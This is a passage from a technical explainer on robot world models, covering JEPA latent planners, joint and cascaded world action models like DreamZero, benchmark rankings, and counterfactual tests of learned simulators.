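E is the error that remains however much computation goes into training, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. If γ is zero, this is an ordinary power law, in which every tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the error above E. If γ is positive, that fraction grows with each tenfold increase. With the constants for real-robot recordings, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations removes about 46% of the error above E, the next tenfold increase removes 58%, and the one after that removes 67%.

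The researchers fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the two largest. On real-robot recordings, its predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary power law.

The formula also implies that more training of this kind would reduce the error only slightly. E is about 0.22 for the real-robot recordings, and at the largest training budget, 9.5 × 10²² operations, the part above E makes up only 2% or 3% of the predicted error. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress probably requires a larger and more varied set of robot recordings, which are much scarcer than text.

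### Abilities that appear with scale

A lower prediction error matters only if robots do better with it. Zholus and colleagues built four tasks in simulated kitchens and ran the models at different stages of training:

| Task | Training operations at which models begin to succeed |
|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | about 10²⁰ |
| Do the same while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reach round an appliance | about 10²¹ |
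| Push a bag of flour across the counter | about 10²² |

This order fits what each task requires a model to predict. Predicting where the hand will go requires little more than learning how the arm responds to commands. Reaching round a coffee machine also requires predicting that the hand can't pass through it. In the pushing task, the hand starts and ends in the same place and only the bag moves, so a model that predicts the arm perfectly but ignores the bag would predict that staying still works as well as pushing. The bag only had to move towards its target for a trial to count as a success, but no model managed this until about 10²² operations.

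For the appliance task, training on longer rollouts made a large difference. The models were first trained to predict from their own output for only two steps, like V-JEPA 2-AC, but the robot planned five steps ahead. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, and the 300-million-parameter model did better than the billion-parameter one. The researchers then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts, after which success rose steadily with computation. Plans from the smaller models still left the hand stuck on the wrong side of the appliance, while plans from larger models moved it round.

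The longer rollouts also lowered E, so the limit in the scaling law depends partly on how people train the models. But this version of the training also used higher-resolution images, which may explain some of the improvement. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each training step took more than three times as much computation.

### RoboJEPA beside vision-language-action models

In trials on a real Franka arm, the RoboJEPA models were given only a single image of the final result. The robot planned five movements ahead, carried out two and then planned again. Each round of the search tried 4,096 five-movement plans, and the first search of an attempt had 15 rounds, so it required about 307,000 predictions. A cluster of graphics processors completed that search in several seconds.

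Zholus and colleagues ran 30 trials of each task per model. For reference, they also ran 50 trials with each of two VLAs from Physical Intelligence, π0.5 and the older π0-FAST:

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | Image | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | Image | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion | Image | 50% | 24% | 10% |
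| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | Image | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Some of these percentages don't fit the stated numbers of trials. For example, 5% of 50 trials would be 2.5 successes. The actual numbers of trials must sometimes have been different, which makes small gaps between the percentages even less meaningful.

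Size clearly helped with grasping and lifting. The small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, and they rarely recovered from a bad approach, while the larger ones could adjust and try again. The trend is much weaker for picking and placing, where the smallest model succeeded 17% of the time and the largest 27%, a difference of about three successes in 30 trials.

π0.5 can grasp objects, even though it scored only 5% on the grasping task. It put the object in the right place 53% of the time, and a robot normally has to grasp an object to do that. The researchers suspect that π0.5 didn't respond properly to the grasping instruction, because verbs such as "lift" are rare in the Droid recordings, most of which show picking and placing. The table therefore doesn't show that world models are better at grasping and VLAs are better at placing.

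The goal image avoids this problem because it shows exactly where the hand and the object should end up. It gives the robot far more information than a sentence does, but someone has to produce it. To take the photograph in these trials, a researcher ran a preset arm movement and placed the object in the gripper by hand. For a person at home, doing this would probably take at least as much effort as moving the cup themselves.

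RoboJEPA and the VLAs also differed in their training and controls. Both VLAs had extra training on Droid alone, while RoboJEPA learned from a mixture that included it. RoboJEPA moved the hand without turning it and stopped after each movement, whereas the VLAs adjusted the speed of every joint 15 times a second. Zholus and colleagues therefore present the VLA results as context, not as a direct comparison. The different sizes of RoboJEPA can be compared much more directly, because they all had the same goals, controls and search.

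V-JEPA 2-AC scored 65% to 80% at picking and placing, compared with 27% for RoboJEPA, but V-JEPA 2-AC's task was easier because it had two intermediate images to guide it. The difference therefore also doesn't show that RoboJEPA is worse.

### Representations that lose the object

Planning in a latent space can fail even if the predictor makes few errors, because the representation may leave out something the task depends on. Zholus and colleagues had a version of this problem when they first tried to build on the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, as their predictors became unstable when made larger. Switching to the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder solved this, although it is hardly better at recognising actions in video and scores lower on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% against 66.0%). V-JEPA 2.1 is stronger on spatial detail. When other researchers used simple probes to estimate the distance of objects from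 the camera, its error was less than half that of V-JEPA 2. Zholus and colleagues suspect that information about where things are matters more for planning than whatever the physics test measures, but this remains a guess because the two encoders also differ in size and training.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small model whose encoder and predictor learn together from pixels, as an alternative to freezing a large encoder. Its loss includes a Gaussian term to prevent collapse. The model does well on PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a large T-shaped block.

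Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, replaced the T-shaped block in PushT with several small objects. A model of this type that had succeeded in 98% of PushT trials then succeeded in 3 out of 1,200. Probes could not recover the position of the disc or of any object from its representations, and its predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

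The reason is that the loss only slightly penalizes an encoder for ignoring everything that moves. When the disc moved randomly, it seldom hit anything, and only 0.37% of the image changed per step, compared with 0.64% in PushT. The Gaussian term does not help, because it requires the representations to vary without determining what they should vary with.

Strohm and colleagues' remedy is to add an inverse-dynamics loss. A small extra network h has to work out the action from the representations before and after it:

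Inverse-dynamics loss = ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

If the encoder drops the position of the disc, h can't determine which way the disc moved, and this loss stays high. Engineers discard h after training. The average success rate rose from 0.3% to 35%. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that h was trained on false ones, the rate stayed at 0.3%, which shows that the benefit comes from the information in the actions.

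The average is inflated, though, by trials in which the disc only had to move to a target area by itself. The model succeeded in 99% of these. When it had to push an object in a straight line, it succeeded in 24%, compared with 20% for a policy that always moved in the same direction regardless of the goal. On a harder version that required steering the object, the model succeeded in 16% and the fixed-direction policy in none. A hand-written program with access to all the positions solved both kinds of pushing task every time, so the tasks were possible.

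An inverse-dynamics loss doesn't guarantee that h contains any information about the cup, because a robot's movement is usually clear from the positions of its own arm. Strohm and colleagues still recovered the object positions in their experiment.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, fill the gap by using measurements. Another small network has to predict the physical state, such as positions and velocities, from two consecutive representations. They call this state alignment, and it too is necessary only during training. They tested it on four simulated tasks, alongside published results for LeWorldModel and for DINO-WM, which plans with a frozen image encoder:

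| Model | Move between rooms | Reach with a jointed arm | Push a T-shaped block | Move a cube with an arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 94% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and state alignment | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

State alignment improved on inverse dynamics alone in every task, by as much as 22 percentage points for reaching. The gaps of one or two points in the table mean little, since each test had only 50 different problems. The larger difficulty is getting the measurements outside a simulator. A simulator provides the position of every object, but a real robot can measure the angles of its own joints and not the position of a cup, so somebody would have to add sensors or markers while recording the training data.

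*Slot-JEPA* (2026) takes a third approach, representing a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of image patches. On robot-arm tasks with goal images, its model succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so poor predictions explain only part of the gap. Even when the researchers used real images instead of predicted ones, the measure used to choose actions tracked the hand's distance from its goal less reliably with V-JEPA 2.1 than with Slot-JEPA.

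### When closer is not better

The distance between two representations is a crude measure of progress. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this distance ranked actions reliably only for nearby targets, although the goals were up to 53 steps away. Using a perfect simulator did not remove the limit. Better prediction can't help when the planner has to move away from the goal before approaching it.

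The usual remedy is to have an upper-level model propose intermediate goals for a lower-level planner, so that no person has to supply the images. According to He and colleagues, one such system raised a real Franka arm's success rate at picking and placing from 0% to 70%. But the proposed goals are often unreachable. In a long version of PushT, a planner succeeded 52.7% of the time without intermediate goals and 38.7% of the time with proposed ones. Using real future states as the goals raised its success rate to 73.3%, so the lower-level planner was capable enough and the drop came from the proposed goals.

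If a cup stands in front of a closed drawer, an upper level that predicts only how scenes change may still propose "drawer half open", because open drawers are common on the way to the goal. The lower level then pulls, and the cup blocks the drawer. He and colleagues instead train the upper level to predict where the lower-level planner will end up if it pursues a given goal. The upper level then predicts that pulling will leave the drawer shut, so it proposes moving the cup first.

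They also show mathematically how much farther ahead this could let a system plan. If the lower level can plan H steps ahead and each of K upper levels proposes up to M intermediate goals, the system can reach goals H × Mᴷ steps away, while computation grows only in proportion to K. With H = 5, M = 3 and K = 2, it can reach goals 45 steps away. The proof assumes that the world model and the search are both perfect, which isn't true of any robot.

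In simulation, the method solved 50.7% of a set of long household tasks. It matched V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate with about 1/44 as many predictions per decision. The upper level can learn what the planner can reach only from the planner's attempts, and the researchers allowed about 10,000 practice attempts for each set of tasks. They report that practice also helped on a real robot, but 10,000 attempts there would take a very long time.

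Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replace the distance itself. They train a predictor, S-JEPA, to remove noise. During training, it receives the representation of a real future scene mixed with random noise, along with the current scene and the actions, and has to recover the clean version. To judge a plan, the robot adds noise to the representation of the goal and has the network clean it up, given the planned actions:

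cost(a) = Σ λ × (average of ‖cleaned goal, given a − goal‖²)

The sum covers several levels of noise, each with a weight λ. If the actions are likely to lead to the goal, the network recovers the goal well and the cost is low. Hu and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, the cost is an upper bound on −log p(goal | a) up to a constant, so a low-cost plan makes the goal probable.

The older method is the special case in which noise hides the goal completely. The network can then only return the average of the possible futures, and the cost becomes the squared distance between that average and the goal. That distance is a poor guide when an action can have different results. If a hard push either topples a cup or leaves it standing, the average resembles neither result, so a robot trying to topple the cup might reject the push. With less noise, the goal still looks like a toppled cup,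 and the network can recover it because toppling is one of the likely results. In a simulated test with uncertain outcomes, planning with the new cost reached the goal 86% of the time, compared with 38% for the distance.

The network evaluates a whole sequence of actions in one pass, so the robot doesn't need a rollout. On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials with a goal image, compared with 60 for the distance.

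S-JEPA also accepts typed instructions, so nobody has to photograph the result beforehand. The network generates several representations of scenes that would satisfy the instruction, and the planner uses them as goals. The arm completed 94 of 100 trials this way. But if a goal is further ahead than the longest interval the model has learned to predict, the planner ranks the right actions no better than chance.

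## Robot trials of models that predict the future and the action together

V-JEPA 2-AC has to search through thousands of movements because it can predict what a movement will do but can't generate one. A *world action model* (WAM) avoids the search. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and predicts both what the robot will see and the movements that should make it happen.

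Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in *World Action Models*, a survey, define these systems by the probabilities they learn. In slightly simplified form, with h for the history, g for the instruction, a for a sequence of movements and o′ for the future observation, the definitions are

VLA: p(a | h, g)

Action-conditioned world model: p(o′ | h, a)

WAM: p(o′, a | h, g)

An action-conditioned model can compare the outcomes of a 5 cm push and a 7 cm push. A WAM receives a goal instead of a push. If it returns a 5 cm push and a video of the cup staying on the table, its output doesn't show what a 7 cm push would have done. In principle, dividing p(o′, a | h, g) by p(a | h, g) gives the missing prediction. But a WAM learns mostly from demonstrations, which rarely include pushing a cup off a table, so it has little data for predicting the result of such a push.

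### Video first, then movements

A *cascaded* WAM predicts a video of the future and then infers which movements would produce it. The second step is inverse dynamics, as in the Minecraft agent Mirror. UniPi, from 2023, was an early robot system of this kind.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, built a more recent model, Fast-WAM-IDM, to compare with other designs. It combines Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, with an action network that has 1 billion. The video network takes the current image and random noise, and turns the noise into a short clip in ten steps. The action network uses the video network's representation of that clip to generate 32 commands by flow matching.

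In training, the action network can use video of what actually happened next, but on the robot it gets predicted video, which contains errors. Yuan and colleagues therefore added noise to the real video half the time. Planning one sequence of commands took 810 milliseconds.

### Both at once: DreamZero

A *joint* world action model (WAM) generates the video and the robot's movements together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a joint model from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters that started as a Wan video generator. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds, which for a two-armed robot is eight video frames and 48 commands.

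With Z for the compressed video, A for the commands, and ε and ε′ for random noise, the loss is

Loss = Σ w(τ) ‖v(τZ + (1 − τ)ε, τA + (1 − τ)ε′, τ, h, g) − (Z − ε, A − ε′)‖²

This is the flow-matching loss used by many VLAs, extended to cover the video, with a weight w for each noise level τ. The video and the commands always have the same amount of noise, and one network removes it from both. Ye and colleagues expected this to keep the video and commands better aligned than separate networks would.

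Once the robot has moved, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones, so errors in one video don't carry over to the next. The memory holds only about 6.6 seconds, which is too short to include which drawer the robot opened a minute earlier.

Joint models are now commercial products. In November 2026 the video company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a joint model with 27 billion parameters, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026).

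### DreamZero against vision-language-action models

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places. The operators did many different things instead of repeating a few tasks. The researchers trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings. They also trained a separate DreamZero on the Droid recordings of Franka arms. All tests took place in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects, and the scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks:

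| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks, AgiBot | 62.2% | 27.4% | close to 0% |
| Ten new tasks, AgiBot | 39.5% | 16.3% | under 1% |
| Twenty new tasks, Franka | 49% | 33% | not tested |

The new AgiBot tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned some partial credit.

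Each AgiBot figure comes from 80 trials, so the gaps there are probably real. The Franka result is much less certain. If only finished tasks count, DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 trials, GR00T in 5 and π0.5 in 3.

Size doesn't explain DreamZero's lead. A VLA with 14 billion parameters made no progress on easy pick-and-place tasks after a shorter training run on the same data, while DreamZero reached 50%. But VLAs that learn from far more robot data can fold laundry and make espresso, so the experiment mainly shows that a pretrained video generator can learn more than a VLA from 500 hours of varied robot data. The lead shrank when the researchers trained every model on 12 to 40 hours of data from one task. DreamZero then did about as well as the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables, and clearly better only at packing fruit.

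DreamZero can also learn from video without action labels. Its score on nine of the new tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% after 12 minutes of video of people doing them, or to 55.4% after 20 minutes of video of a different robot instead. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

### RoboArena and other rankings

*RoboArena* (2025) describes an alternative to developers' own tests. People in different laboratories try two policies on the same task and report which did better, and the organisers combine these comparisons into a single ranking.

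In early June 2026, Spirit v1.6, a VLA from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led with 1,924 points, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and DreamZero had 1,763. If the points follow the standard Elo scale used in chess, DreamZero would win about 28% of its comparisons with Spirit v1.6.

This ranking is weak evidence that the VLA was better. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that confidence in Spirit's position was low because it rested on few trials, and that some teams that had volunteered to assess policies did not complete all their assigned evaluations. In mid-June, Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organisers had found some evidence of manipulation and taken steps against it.

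Simulated tests don't show a clear winner either. In June results from RoboLab, a benchmark that NVIDIA runs itself, DreamZero completed 140 of 420 trials in one group and π0.5 completed 142. π0.5 did better in a second group (24% against 18%), and DreamZero did better in a third (26% against 22%).

A WAM from the Chinese company Manifold AI led the main simulated ranking of the RoboDojo benchmark with 36.05% success, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a news report from 1 December. Agents that write programs can score higher. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reproduces RoboDojo results from 24 October in which an agent combined with a WAM averaged 39.4%, one combined with a VLA averaged 31.4%, and the agent PyRUA-Lean averaged 50.4%. The agents differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the WAM.

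Playground, which sells evaluations, combines many benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On 23 November, LLMs held the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every dedicated robot model, but they were slow. On a set of real robots, the best LLM completed a tenth of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

### Better training or a glimpse of the future?

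Predicting video could help a robot in two ways. Learning to predict video might teach the network how objects move, which would be useful even if the robot never generated a video at run time. Or the predicted future might help the robot choose its movements as it runs.

To separate the two, Yuan and colleagues built Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video but doesn't let the action network read the future. On the robot, it processes only the current image and then generates commands. They compared it with cascaded and joint versions, and with a version that never trained on video prediction:

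| Version | RoboTwin (two simulated arms) | LIBERO (one simulated arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Video first, then movements | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Both at once | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| No training on video prediction | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating the future made almost no difference, while removing the video training lowered performance by 4 to 8 points. When a real robot folded towels, removing that training reduced success to 10%. This looks like strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from the video training. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per plan, less than a quarter of the cascaded version's time.

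However, these tests used tasks that the models had practised. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison with the same Wan generator and found a similarly small gap on familiar tasks, 97.8% against 96.9%. They then changed the conditions:

| Simulated test | Reads the generated future | Never reads the future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
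| Changed lighting, cameras, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per plan | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

The fourth row has the largest gap. Both models learned what the new tasks look like from videos without action labels. A model whose action network uses the predicted future can work out the movements from the predicted scene, using the inverse dynamics it learned on other tasks. If the action network can't use that prediction, the new videos help it very little.

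In a further test, Zhou and colleagues found that the action network doesn't need a finished video of the future. They ran the video network once on pure noise and fed the resulting activations to the action network. That single pass gave nearly all of the benefit, and nine more denoising steps changed the results by less than two points. As with S-JEPA, a network given only noise predicts the average of the possible futures, so the first pass already contains a blurred forecast.

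Simple-WAM uses this shortcut. In half of its training examples the future is pure noise, so the network often trains on the same kind of input it receives on the robot. The noise matters because the video generator was trained to work with it. When the researchers replaced it with zeros, success in one group of new tasks with training video fell from 97% to 10%. On a real two-armed robot, Simple-WAM completed a new task in 88% of trials after training on video of it, compared with 69% for the model that generated the whole future and 10% for the model that never used the future as input.

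Zhou and colleagues used a video generator with 5 billion parameters that had not previously been trained on robot data, and they don't know whether the results hold for larger models. Training on more robot data may also help as much as predicting the future does. π0.5, which was trained on a lot of robot data, scored 84.4% under the changed conditions, higher than Simple-WAM.

Other experiments support both explanations but are easy to misread. In *MoWAM* (2026), success fell from 76.0% to 65.7% without a prediction of the robot's motion, and to 33.1% without training on future video. But the second version used a frozen video network, which couldn't adapt to robot footage at all. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports that hiding the predicted futures at run time lowered success on LIBERO from 97.4% to 93.1%. A version that had never learned to predict the future scored 96.1%, so some of the drop probably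 came from removing an input that the network had learned to rely on.

*Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) reports that reading features of the predicted future raised the success rate under changed conditions from 53.6% to 58.5%. Adding a training signal based on *latent actions*, codes that stand for movements, raised it to 76.7%. With that signal alone, the rate was only 54.8%. A forecast seems to help much more when the network has also learned how to turn it into movement.

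### Delay and wasted pixels

DreamZero originally needed 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven plans a second, by optimising the model and running it on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors. They note that VLAs can run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards.

The last part of the speedup came from using one denoising step instead of four. This cut the ordinary model's progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%. A version called DreamZero-Flash reached 74% with one step, because it was trained to generate clean commands while the video was still mostly noise. These figures are rough, with only ten trials per version, but they fit the finding that a blurred prediction of the future is often enough for choosing actions.

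Much of the computation goes into details that don't affect the movement, such as the grain of the table. MoWAM avoids this at run time by predicting only how the robot will move. Shen and colleagues see a general trend towards generating less of the future. But Ye and colleagues found that leaving out the video and generating only the commands would hardly speed up DreamZero, because its running time depends mainly on the number of denoising steps and network layers.

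### Futures the robot cannot carry out

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. For example, if the video shows the gripper lifting a cup by a handle the cup doesn't have, the gripper will close on air even if the commands match the video perfectly. Larger video models make fewer such mistakes. On easy picking and placing, a version of DreamZero with 5 billion parameters scored 21%, and the full-sized model scored 50%. Even the full-sized model is poorly suited to tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

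A *world-language-action model* predicts an intention in words as well as the future and the robot's movements. For the instruction "clear the table", the intention might be "lift the cup by its sides". This could rule out some unsuitable futures, and an engineer could read it to find out why the robot did something odd. But the movement can still fail even if the intention is sensible.

τ0-WM adds a check on the movement itself. It has one interface that proposes actions and another that predicts their outcomes and scores them. The first is a policy and the second is an action-conditioned world model. Shen and colleagues still count such a system as a WAM, because the predicted outcome decides which action the robot takes. For the cup, the first interface might propose pushes of 4, 5 and 7 cm, and the second should give the 7 cm push a low score because it predicts a fall.

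Each candidate needs its own prediction, so checking eight one after another at 0.15 seconds each would take 1.2 seconds. The second interface also needs training data that include bad pushes, or it may predict that the cup stays on the table after all three pushes.

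## Checks on whether a learned simulator can be trusted

τ0-WM can reject a 7 cm push only if it correctly predicts that the push will knock the cup off the table. Engineers also use learned simulators to compare policies without running a robot, so they need to know which predictions to believe. Sharp, realistic video is not enough. Four properties matter, and a model can have some without the others:

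| Property | Example of a failure | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Looking real | The cup has smeared edges | People or image-quality models rate the frames |
| Obeying physics | The cup sinks into the table | People or vision-language models look for violations |
| Responding to the action | The cup stays on the table after a 7 cm push | Researchers compare the predictions for several actions with the real results |
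| Staying consistent | The cup vanishes after the arm hides it | Researchers run the simulator for longer and look for drift |

A video in which the cup survives a 7 cm push can look real, obey the laws of physics and stay consistent, but still mislead the robot if the real cup would not survive that push.

### Physics inside and outside the training range

In an early controlled test, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The models were passive predictors that received the first three frames, enough to work out the velocity, and predicted the rest.

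For rolling balls with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the best model's average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring the true videos in the same way. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. The models seemed to imitate the closest training example. For instance, if the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball might suddenly reverse.

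New combinations of familiar objects were easier. When Kang and colleagues increased the training data from 6 combinations of objects to 60, the share of implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

Large pretrained video generators can learn some physical laws quite precisely when they are fine-tuned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, fine-tuned six of them on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received an image and a record of the ceiling's movement, and learned with the usual flow-matching loss, which contains no equations of motion.

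A lamp swings more slowly when it swings widely. For a maximum angle θ, in radians, the time per swing is approximately

T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing. Going from 10° to 60° lengthens each swing by about 7%. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos, but five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swing.

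From a single image of the lamp at 60°, only one model, Wan, reproduced the effect, and only in three of four runs. Another model, Hunyuan, could continue a swing correctly, but from a single image it left the lamp frozen in mid-air. In further tests with a rocking block, the models also handled brief impacts less well than sustained motion, which is a concern for robots because grasping and pushing involve sudden contact.

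### Current scores on everyday physics

Everyday scenes rarely have an equation to check a video against. For *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a checklist for each of 245 captions before generating any videos. For a caption about somebody turning a key switch on a desk lamp and the lamp lighting up, the checklist includes the events the video must show and the visible signs that count as physical violations.

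The checklist gives each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for matching the caption and one for physics. The worst violation caps the physics score. An impossible event, such as one object passing through another, caps it at 1, and an error in a central interaction caps it at 2. Further serious violations lower the score. A video passes if both scores are at least 4. An AI agent made the first assessment, and people checked every verdict.

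These are the averages for two commercial models and four small open ones, out of ten that the researchers tested in November 2026:

| Model | Matches the caption | Physics | Videos that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 3.77 | 3.99 | 44.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.68 | 3.57 | 36.2% |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 2.63 | 2.85 | 7.9% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, 2 billion | 2.45 | 3.37 | 6.7% |
| CogVideoX1.5, 5 billion | 2.41 | 2.88 | 5.3% |
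| LTX-Video, 2 billion | 2.27 | 3.04 | 4.1% |

The physics score alone can be misleading. In scenes about light, the small Cosmos model averaged 4.36 for physics, higher than Seedance's 3.96, but only 12.5% of its videos passed, compared with 49% of Seedance's. Chen and colleagues found that models often avoid physical errors by not showing the event, such as a lamp being switched on.

Seedance also scored highest in *PVBench* (2026), which measures the motion of objects in generated videos. Its scores in seven areas ranged from 30.0 to 92.2 out of 100. Models generally scored much lower on physics than on visual quality or matching the prompt.

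Benchmarks without human checks need more caution. *Principia* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones. Most models did little better than guessing, and the best was right 67% of the time.

None of these tests gives the model a robot's action, so they are weak evidence about simulators for robots.

### When an accident becomes routine

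Video models also tend to predict that things will go normally. For *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of real accidents, such as a running child tripping. They cut each clip at the moment the accident became unavoidable and had four video models continue a subset.

Human reviewers judged that the continuation showed the same event as the real recording in 7% to 14% of cases, depending on the model. More often, the models returned to calm, routine motion. In another test, the prompt included a warning written by a different AI model that had seen only the part of the recording before the accident. With the warning, the rate for Wan-2.7 rose from 14% to 62%, while the other three models reached between 9% and 19%.

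At least for Wan-2.7, then, the problem was often in predicting a fall from the images, not in drawing one. A robot's simulator with the same weakness would be least reliable when something is about to go wrong.

### Same start, different actions

A *counterfactual test* checks whether a model responds to the action by keeping the starting image fixed and changing the action. Comparing a prediction with an ordinary recording doesn't show this. If a gripper is lined up with a cup, the recording probably shows it lifting the cup, so a model that ignores the action will usually be right.

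Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, took successful robot movements and altered them so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. They call the tendency to predict success anyway *optimism bias*, and measure it as

Optimism bias = failing actions for which the model predicts success ÷ all failing actions

This bias appeared across the 12 model configurations tested. Neither larger models nor models that produced better-looking video reliably followed actions better.

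Their explanation is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the starting image alone suggests success. Suppose 95% of the recorded attempts that start from similar images succeed. The model detects the loose grip but underweights it, as if a loose grip were only five times as likely in a failed attempt as in a successful one. The odds of success are then 0.95 × 1 to 0.05 × 5, so the model still gives success a 79% probability.

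In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter by carrying out the altered movements, since some might succeed. They used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts actions, future images and a value for how well an attempt will go. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

They then trained one version further on ordinary data and another on data that also included the altered movements and their real results. The added data came only from a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO-Goal. The last column shows how often the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%:

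| Tasks and training | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures | Success valued above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, ordinary data | 80% | 31% | 50% |
| LIBERO-Goal, with altered movements | 30% | 38% | 74% |
| LIBERO-10, ordinary data | 3% | 99% | 48% |
| LIBERO-10, with altered movements | 3% | 99% | 49% |

The model trained on ordinary data could not distinguish successes from failures in either set of tasks. It had hardly any optimism bias in LIBERO-10, but only because it predicted failure for nearly everything. A low bias is therefore useful only if the model also recognises successes. The new data helped considerably in LIBERO-Goal but also caused more false alarms, and it did not help in LIBERO-10. In three repeat training runs, the model was even more optimistic than in the table, with an average of 38% over all four runs.

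Xu and colleagues compared a video model's predicted images with recordings of a real robot arm succeeding and failing at picking up and placing a cup. After the model was trained further on successes alone, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing movements looked more like the success than the failure. When the training data included altered movements, the number fell to 10 of 30 for one trained model and 12 of 30 for another.

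Adding a policy's ordinary failed attempts helped much less than adding the same number of altered movements. With ordinary failures, the model scored successes above failures by an average of only 0.014, compared with 0.124 with altered movements. This is probably because ordinary failures often start from different situations than successes, so a model can learn to associate the situation with failure. When a success and a failure start from the same situation, only the action distinguishes them.

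More robot data does not remove the uncertainty either. In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter video model on 2 million robot recordings. They describe what it learned about physics as a probability distribution over plausible outcomes, and the model sometimes generates impossible ones. One generated video is therefore a poor test. If a real push topples the cup 90% of the time, a good simulator should topple it in about 90 of 100 runs.

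Some developers have not yet run a counterfactual test. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a model for robots, outlines a careful version that tries several actions from the same starting state, but leaves it for future work.

### Keeping track of the cup

A physics engine stores the cup's position as numbers, but a video model usually has to recover it from recent frames. The model can therefore lose the position if the arm hides the cup for longer than the model's memory lasts.

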